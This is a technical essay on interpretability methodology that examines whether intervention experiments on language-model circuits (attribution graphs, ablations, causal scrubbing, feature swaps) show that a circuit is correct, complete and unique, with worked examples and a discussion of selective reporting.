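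Many rival labels cannot explain a run of such successes. Suppose the component merely matters for answering the question, and disturbing it would produce the predicted year one time in ten. If the swaps are independent, the probability of five successes in a row is then 1 in 100,000. If the year label is right and each swap works 90 percent of the time, the probability is 59 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 59,000, compared with 9 for a single swap. In practice the ratio will be lower, because swaps on the same prompt are not fully independent.

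The swaps on the Dallas prompt have this form, with five places and five different answers. "Sacramento" is weaker evidence than "Constantinople" because it had already reached 33 percent when the researchers only suppressed "Dallas". Together, the five swaps make it very unlikely that the injected features just disrupt the model or make it name any capital.

Repeating these swaps would never rule out some rival labels. A component that seems to hold the year 2000 might instead hold the answer, 2001, since both labels always predict the same output. A different question would distinguish them. If researchers insert the component into "The year before 2023 is", the model should produce "1999" if the component holds the year, but still "2001" if it holds the answer. Researchers could also inject the California features into a prompt that asks for the largest city in a state. The model should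 answer "Los Angeles" if the features represent California, but not if they represent the answer "Sacramento". Huang and colleagues used two tasks for most of their concepts, because components with the same vague label can have different functions.

Other rival labels differ from the human label only in when they predict the feature will be active. The "coff" feature could help change "tea" to "coffee" in many sentences about breakfast without anyone learning that it also responds to "coffin". Researchers would have to search other texts to find this out.

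A third kind of rival label describes a property that always changes along with the labelled one in the tests. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, researchers cannot tell from the results which one a feature represents. Similarly, switching from Dallas to Oakland changes both the state and the region, so the injected features might represent the West Coast rather than California. To test this, researchers can also inject features from prompts about Portland and Seattle. If the features represent individual states, the model should answer "Salem" with the Portland features and "Olympia" with the Seattle features. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between all pairs of US states include neighbours like these, although their scoring rule also counted successes that came from changing the answer features.

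## Does it prove that the circuit is complete?

A circuit is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. A successful intervention is almost no evidence of completeness, because researchers run it in the original model, where every component they missed is still working.

In the earlier toy model, the margin is 3a + 2b − 1 and both components equal 1. Suppose a researcher has found only a, and reports a circuit in which a promotes the correct answer. Setting a to zero lowers the margin by 3, as expected, and doubling a raises it by 3. Both results would be the same if b contributed 200 instead of 2, or nothing at all. The results are therefore equally likely whether a is the whole circuit or part of a larger one (a likelihood ratio of 1), and repeating the experiment doesn't change that. The California swap would likewise have worked just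 as well if nobody had noticed the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Features don't capture all of a model's activity. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, which is represented by error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace an answer back past them. In one example, a user asks for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

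An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns also doesn't explain why information moved from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the graph, features active on the "B" of the second option connect directly to that answer. This is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C. Suppressing those features would presumably make "B" less likely, so the graph would pass the usual test even though it leaves out how the model picked 1945. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

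A model's answer can also depend on a feature staying off, but an attribution graph shows only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for people and questions the model recognises suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan can show what promotes "basketball", but not what kept the model from declining to answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin". This works when a researcher already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to search, including any dormant backups.

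Cross-layer transcoders can hide steps by merging them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this back-and-forth. If the original model does work this way, the simpler cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

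Finally, researchers prune features that the transcoder did find, and typically remove all but one in 500 edges.

### What the attention update recovered

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly closed the attention gap. An attention head computes a score for how strongly one position, the query, should attend to another, the key. The score depends on the residual stream at both positions, so if each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

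score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × (fᵢ · W · gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. The largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

For the question about the war, the researchers found a fairly small set of heads that attend to options where "correct answer" features are active. These heads seem to always favour correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features on option B and injected them on option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

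The update also adds detail to an example in which Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". The new analysis suggests that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the calculations of 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead.

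Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that without freezing, when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts doing so. If they are right, those later heads belong in a complete account of the behaviour, even though they do little until an earlier head stops attending to "Sally".

Another gap is that the method doesn't automatically identify the inhibitory effects that keep a head from attending to other positions. Positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to one may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. The researchers also had to switch from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. Those edges may be harder to interpret, or may apply only to one prompt.

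### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. Der and colleagues, who apply both scores to conversations, define the completeness score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. They define the replacement score as the fraction of the prompt's influence on the output that travels entirely through features.

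Suppose a token activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. Suppose also that each step gets 80 percent of its input from the step before and 20 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80 percent of the input to every node is accounted for. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths with no error nodes.

One representative graph from the 18-layer research model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. The much lower replacement score is to be expected from longer paths, where errors can enter at more places.

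Pruning lowers the scores, since the researchers count pruned nodes as errors. On a different prompt, an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Both scores describe the graph, so neither would fall because the graph omits something it cannot represent. A graph for a multiple-choice question could score close to 1 without explaining why the model attended to option B. Likewise, a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not score lower for leaving out the "can't answer" features.

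The small diagrams that most readers see, such as the one with six supernodes for Dallas, contain far less than a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to explain the behaviour. The diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" parts on purpose, so a low sufficiency score might only reflect an editorial choice. But without any score, readers cannot tell whether a diagram omits only a few routine parts or much of the mechanism.

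Neuronpedia now calculates versions of both scores for hand-made diagrams. Only features that a researcher has placed in a group count as explained, according to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The scores are still calculated from the replacement model's graph, so they don't account for anything that graph fails to capture.

### Removing everything outside the circuit

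A stricter approach is to disable the rest of the original model and see what the circuit can do alone. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They switched off every attention head outside their 26-head circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

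Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and F for the average margin between the right and the wrong name. C∖K means the circuit with a set of components K removed, and M∖K means the model with the same components removed. The researchers proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit, so the two still match after the same damage.
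- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The toy model shows why completeness requires more than faithfulness. Suppose again that the circuit contains only a. The table compares this circuit with the whole model in two cases. In the first, the contributions of a and b add up. In the second, the margin is 5 × max(a, b) − 1, so either component alone is enough to produce the full margin.

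| | Whole model | Circuit with only a | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, nothing deleted | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Additive, a deleted | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Either is enough, nothing deleted | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Either is enough, a deleted | 4 | −1 | 5 |

In the additive version, the incomplete circuit still gives the correct answer, so a researcher who checks only answers will not notice that b is missing. Deleting a reveals the omission, because the circuit's margin falls to −1 and it outputs the alternative, while the model's margin stays at 1 and its answer remains correct. If either component alone is enough to produce the full margin, the circuit and the model have the same margin until someone deletes a.

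In GPT-2, the full model had an average margin of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, reaching 87 percent of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads with a similar role, and found only small gaps. But when they searched for the worst subsets by adding one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's margin. They could not explain most of these subsets, which mixed heads with different roles.

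The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it looked at least as good as the fuller circuit by that measure. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. If the researchers had tested only faithfulness, they would have had no reason to include the backup heads.

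Even the fuller circuit can be complete only with respect to attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running when they tested it. The model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. A study of three well-known circuits, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, identifies six ways such experiments often vary and finds that the scores are highly sensitive to them.

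### Gates that hide components

Researchers usually build circuits by testing one connection at a time and keeping those that matter. How well this works depends on how a component combines its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers AND gates, OR gates and a third kind, the ADDER gate, whose effect grows with each active input.

Most search methods corrupt one input at a time. This finds the inputs to ADDER gates but misses the inputs to OR gates, as also happens in activation patching. Restoring one input at a time also finds the inputs to ADDER gates but misses the inputs to AND gates.

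The usual search may still keep one input to an OR gate, because the last input becomes essential once the search has removed the alternatives. Which input it keeps can depend on the order of the tests, so two runs on the same model can produce different circuits. The resulting circuit can be perfectly faithful, because it needs only one input to each OR gate to reproduce the model's output. Asking for the smallest faithful circuit therefore encourages researchers to discard backup inputs.

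Chen and colleagues ran both searches and compared the results. If only corrupting revealed a connection, they classified it as part of an AND gate. If only restoring revealed it, they classified it as part of an OR gate, and if both did, as part of an ADDER gate. As a check, they removed one or two inputs to the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little.

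They then tested the combined method on GPT-2 small, using the name task and two others, with three search algorithms and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. They measured completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did, by removing the circuit and checking how badly the model performed without it. Removing a circuit found by the combined method hurt the model's performance more than removing one of the same size found by the usual method, though the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. The circuits found by the combined method also varied less between runs.

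On the name task, the inputs to OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, as you would expect of backups. AND gates typically joined different functions. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either, which is somewhat reassuring because theirs are the inputs that both kinds of search can find. But the classification assumes that the two searches keep similar numbers of connections. If one keeps many more than the other, the classification will mislabel some ADDER gates. It also can't identify other kinds of gate, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

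### Testing what the circuit calls irrelevant

If a circuit is complete, everything outside it is irrelevant. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests this directly. A researcher first states a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what each one represents. They then replace activations with those from other inputs, in every way the hypothesis permits at once, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

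For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might claim that the model works out the state, then names its capital, and uses nothing else about the city. To test this, the researcher could replace the activations that represent the state with those from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis could be replaced with those from any prompt in the test set. If the model relied on a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", these replacements would disrupt the shortcut, and the model would do worse.

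Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies its method to induction, the ability to continue "Aunt Sally … Aunt" with "Sally", in a model with two attention layers. Earlier work had found that removing induction heads weakens a model's ability to learn from its context, which is a successful intervention by the usual standard. Yet the simple textbook account of how these heads work preserved only 35 percent of the performance. The figure rose to 86 percent after the researchers let information flow along several more pathways, including one that compares three consecutive tokens instead of one.

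In a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, more detailed hypotheses preserved less. Two versions that each explained part of the mechanism in detail scored 88 and 84 percent, and one that combined them scored 72 percent. Each extra detail permits more replacements, so a mistake or a missing pathway has more ways to lower the score.

A high score does not guarantee completeness, though. If a hypothesis leaves out components that work against the correct answer, scrambling them can improve performance and offset the loss from other omissions. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. Redwood Research called for an adversary who could add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the result most. Few researchers adopted the method. One of its developers later suggested that this was partly because it is awkward to implement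 and "makes your explanations look bad", though others have used it successfully on very small models.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns similar ideas into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's. If it is, some of the relevant information was outside the circuit. The minimality test looks for connections in the circuit that matter no more than irrelevant ones added at random.

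| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits researchers had discovered were still far better than random ones. The name-task circuit, for example, matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. But it failed the independence test, which suggests that something was missing. Removing about 20 percent of its connections also had little effect on its faithfulness, so a circuit can evidently be incomplete and still include unnecessary connections.

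The induction circuit's pass is consistent with the 35 percent from causal scrubbing, because the independence test checks only whether the circuit includes the right connections, while causal scrubbing also tests what information they carry. Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test found no remaining relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one. Their strict tests may set too high a standard for any real circuit, and their looser ones depend on which random circuits they use for comparison. For two circuits, one way of disabling components made removing the circuit look worse than removing the entire model.

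### A near miss in addition

Tests like these require a lot of resources, but a slightly unexpected result from an ordinary intervention can also be a sign that parts are missing from the circuit. In the addition example, 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to double the remaining last digit, 9, and answered 98. But when they suppressed the 9 instead, it answered 91, although doubling the 6 would have given 92.

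One hit and one miss provide no support for the doubling story. Suppose that the story predicts the last digit correctly 90 percent of the time if it is true, and that all ten digits are equally likely if it is false. A hit followed by a miss then has probability 0.9 × 0.1 if the story is true and 0.1 × 0.9 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a researcher reported only the hit, 98, the ratio would appear to be 9.

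The miss doesn't contradict the attribution graph, which implies only that the intervention should disrupt the last digit and leave the rough size of the sum about right. Both answers fit that. But the graph doesn't explain how the model chooses a last digit once one of its inputs is gone. Features for sums near 92 were still active in the experiment, so they may have pulled the answer to 91 without any doubling. Other information about the 9 may have remained outside the suppressed supernode. Or the intervention itself may be responsible, since the researchers reversed the features' activations instead of removing them.

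Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the experiment on many sums. On 32 + 59, for example, suppressing the 9 should give a last digit of 4 if the model doubles the 2, while features for the rough size of the sum would favour answers around 91. If the errors followed the rough size, the doubling explanation would be wrong. If they followed neither pattern, researchers would have reason to look for a component missing from the graph.

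## Does it rule out rival circuits?

More than one explanation could fit the odd answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave when researchers suppressed a digit of 36 + 59. The same is true of results from successful experiments. The California swap counts against the idea that the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, because that link wouldn't lead it to answer "Sacramento". But the swap can't rule out rival circuits that predict the same answer.

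Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one setting of its parameters, given the model's assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standards. Explanations that meet them equally well form an equivalence class, and repeating the tests that define the class cannot distinguish between its members.

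A circuit can have three kinds of rival:

- Rival components: changing different neurons or features has the same effect on the answer.
- Rival algorithms: the same components fit a different account of what they compute.
- Rival features: another dictionary divides the model's activity into different units, which form a different circuit.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues came close to listing every possible explanation of how very small networks behave, which nobody can do for a language model's answer. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to act as an XOR gate, then searched for explanations in two ways.

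In one search, the researchers ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could hold each gate's value. Much as in the California swap, they copied a group's activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every swap, with 159 successful ways of matching them to the neurons.

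Some of these rivals barely differ. In another XOR network from the same study, two interpretations of one circuit differ only in what the last neuron computes from the two neurons that feed into it, p and q. It computes "not p" under one interpretation and "q and not p" under the other.

| Network's inputs | p | q | "Not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
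| Both on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None (set by hand) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input turns off both p and q, so "not p" and "q and not p" give the same output on every ordinary run. Copying p from one run into another can distinguish them, but only if the researcher picks the right run to copy into. If they copy p from a run with one input on into a run with both off, the output should switch on under either interpretation. If they copy it into a run with both on, the output should switch on under "not p" but stay off under "q and not p".

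Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

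It's unclear what this implies for language models, which are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues checked one bigger network, which tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But they counted any circuit that reproduced the network's answers by itself, which is a fairly lenient standard, so some of these circuits would probably fail the stricter tests of completeness.

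### Scar, Simba and 4,096 subsets

Researchers can also search exhaustively within a small group of neurons in a real language model. Yavuz did this in response to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In the demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24 percent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91 percent.

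The 18 neurons matter, but Yavuz points out that the demonstration doesn't show whether four of them would have been enough, or whether a different four would have worked as well. To test this in smaller models, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and kept the ones that each model could answer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar", and repeated the swap with all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

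| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set, all flipped questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping sets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

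Swapping twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. After the full swap, the models' written answers began with the intermediate step, such as "Simba", on 9, 9 and 8 questions respectively. The chosen neurons had much weaker effects on other questions, unlike the neurons with a nearly constant signal in Yavuz's experiment on capitals.

So the full group was rarely needed, and either of two separate parts could often flip the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an initial margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results.

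Simple arithmetic could explain much of the pattern. Suppose that 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1 and that their effects add up. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer. There are 495 such sets, and up to three of them can be chosen without overlap. If the margin is 7.5 and the neurons' effects are unchanged, a set needs eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four.

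The effects in Yavuz's experiment roughly added up, though groups of neurons had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' individual effects. Fewer than 2 percent of pairs clearly departed from this pattern. This looks more like many contributions to one total than two independent routes to the answer. Finding two separate sets of neurons that can each flip the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

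The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz intervened only at the last token and did not trace how the neurons connect. The separate sets met the margin criterion, but Yavuz did not check what the models would write with those sets. Yavuz checked the output of four small sets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", but they were not separate, since they shared two neurons.

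Part of the effect also came from disruption alone. Copying activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent. A set that flips the answer therefore doesn't necessarily carry the intermediate step. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's own 18 neurons, so we can't conclude anything about them from these results.

### When rivals are harmless

Circuits with different components can describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model reads a list of unrelated words in which a sequence of five words appears twice, and it must repeat the word that followed the sequence's first appearance. The researchers made four versions, with words ranging from rare to common, and a fifth with a mixture. For each version, they ran an automatic circuit search three times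 in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on new examples, although the circuits at first looked specialised. Two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 37 percent of their combined connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only about 39 percent.

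To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers added the connections found in only one version's circuits to the core shared by all five. These connections improved accuracy on the other versions 81 to 97 percent as much as on the version they came from. They also swapped the model's internal state at the last token between prompts. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the new state at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts used words of the same frequency.

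Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one circuit from an equivalence class. When two connections are backups for each other, small differences in the examples can determine which one the search keeps.

This kind of non-uniqueness only slightly weakens a claim about the mechanism. Connections found in at least three of the five versions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest, and the attention heads that copy repeated sequences were concentrated in the core that all five versions shared. The claim that the model copies using these heads can therefore be true of the whole class, even though a particular list of 2,000 connections describes just one member. A second graph of the Dallas prompt might also contain different Texas features without weakening the claim that the model goes through Texas, but a graph that passed the same tests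 and went straight from Dallas to Austin would weaken it.

How much a rival matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model on familiar inputs can use whichever member of the class is most convenient, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to know about every route that could produce it. Some rivals might even predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms.

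The finding that the copying circuits are interchangeable would mean little if the method could never detect a real difference. So Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task where the first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that these two routes relied on different components. The circuits for the two routes were not interchangeable, and connections specific to one route did not improve performance on the other.

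The test also has to keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. This rule raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only its own connections, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect and the differences between rivals could be hidden.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. But both tasks are simple, all the pretrained models belong to one family, and the circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs. It is still an open question whether graphs of transcoder features are interchangeable in the same way.

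### Can any algorithm fit any network?

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a way to translate between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables, called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, which treat certain directions in the network's activity as a variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

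There is a proof that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be made to fit any network that solves it, if the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's states can be complicated enough. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart. Roughly, the map can use this information to compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then pick out a state that makes the network produce that output. The algorithm passes every swap test, but much of the computation happens in the map.

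This problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on the task of choosing between two names. With these maps, Pythia models with random weights passed 100 percent of the swap tests, although they cannot do the task. Linear maps were more informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, their score came close to perfect only after the model was trained, and it rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

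Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes such explanations worthless. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a set of allowed maps, so the choice of maps is part of the claim.

One of their examples shows what a restriction can achieve. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A two-step algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. A network could instead have one unit that records whether the first pair matches and a second unit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with the output copying the second unit. This network never checks the second pair separately, yet it fits the two-step algorithm perfectly if "the second pair matches" is defined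 as "the two units agree".

An ordinary intervention distinguishes this network from the two-step algorithm. Flipping the network's first unit doesn't change its answer, but flipping the algorithm's first result reverses its answer. The translation avoids this contradiction only by using a more drastic intervention that also changes how the second unit computes its value. A linear map can't perform this translation, because whether two units agree is not a linear function of their values.

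Geiger and colleagues give a partial reason for preferring linear maps: later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. But some small networks are known to store information non-linearly, so a linear search could miss the right algorithm. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

They also propose judging an explanation by whether it predicts what the model will do on new inputs. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained failed such a test when the prompts contained names that were not in the maps' training data.

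An algorithm can fit a network perfectly without showing which parts of the network implement it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that more than one map can link the same circuit to the same algorithm.

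### Different dictionaries, different circuits

The Dallas circuit is less vulnerable to contrived maps, because researchers train the transcoder without a particular algorithm in mind. But another transcoder could produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reports evidence of this in sparse autoencoders.

Leask and colleagues took features from a large dictionary and inserted them into a smaller one. Some could replace similar existing features. Others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it had been missing information. They then trained another dictionary on the feature directions of an existing one, and found that features in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and the features of a large one are not basic units.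 Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task, unless a different method can find a unique set of features.

A circuit made of features depends on the choice of units. A larger transcoder might split "Texas" into several features with different connections, and the California swap could work equally well with either version. Some conclusions hold when the units change. For example, researchers also found the route from Dallas to Austin when they traced Llama with MLP neurons. But the back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features disappears in the cross-layer graph.

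### Experiments that separate rivals

Trying a new input is often the simplest way to tell two rivals apart. If two circuits were found using different sets of prompts, researchers can test each circuit on the other's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. If one of two algorithms depends on a contrived map, testing with unfamiliar names may be enough to reveal this.

When rival circuits predict the same output for every input, researchers can tell them apart only by putting the model into an internal state that no input produces, which can mean changing several components at once. Suppose two groups of features represent Texas on the Dallas prompt, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. On one account, the model uses the early group to find the capital, and the late group is a by-product. On the rival account, the late group supplies Texas directly.

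If researchers switch both groups to California, both accounts predict "Sacramento". If they switch only the early group and hold the late group at Georgia, the first account predicts "Sacramento" and the second predicts "Atlanta". If each account assigns a 90 percent chance to the answer it predicts and a 5 percent chance to the other answer, seeing either answer would change the odds between the accounts by a factor of 18. If the model instead gave both capitals substantial probability, that would suggest that both groups contribute to the answer and neither account is right.

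## What happens to confidence when only confirming interventions are reported?

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit at ten layers, gets the predicted answer at one, and publishes only that result. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and get the same answer. But readers who think the researcher ran only one test will be too confident in the circuit, because a wrong circuit would also have had ten chances to pass.

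Researchers make many choices between picking a prompt and publishing a figure. When they base a choice on the result of an intervention, the evidence for the finding is weaker. Even choices they make before seeing the result may mean that the finding applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

### From the prompt to the figure

Selection starts with the choice of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the examples in their paper as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Attribution graphs don't explain how the model directs its attention, and Ameisen and colleagues likewise focused on cases where the interesting part of the computation didn't depend on this. In many other cases, they write, this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

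The one-quarter figure is the share of graphs that were informative, not the share of interventions that succeeded. It still suggests that the published cases make the model look more orderly than it is, because tidy mechanisms are presumably easier to find than messy ones.

The poetry experiments have a similar gap. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words, such as "rabbit" in the "grab it" couplet, in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. The "rabbit" poem can't show which explanation is right, because it is one of the poems in which they found such features.

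Researchers then group the features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues group them by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues also had to choose features when they tried to change "small" to "hot" in a prompt asking for an opposite. Many features seemed to respond to only one of those words, so they used the ones with the most influence in the graph. That rule is sensible, but a researcher with a different rule would have tested a different supernode.

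Researchers often let an intervention's result guide their choice of layers and strength. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. They call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

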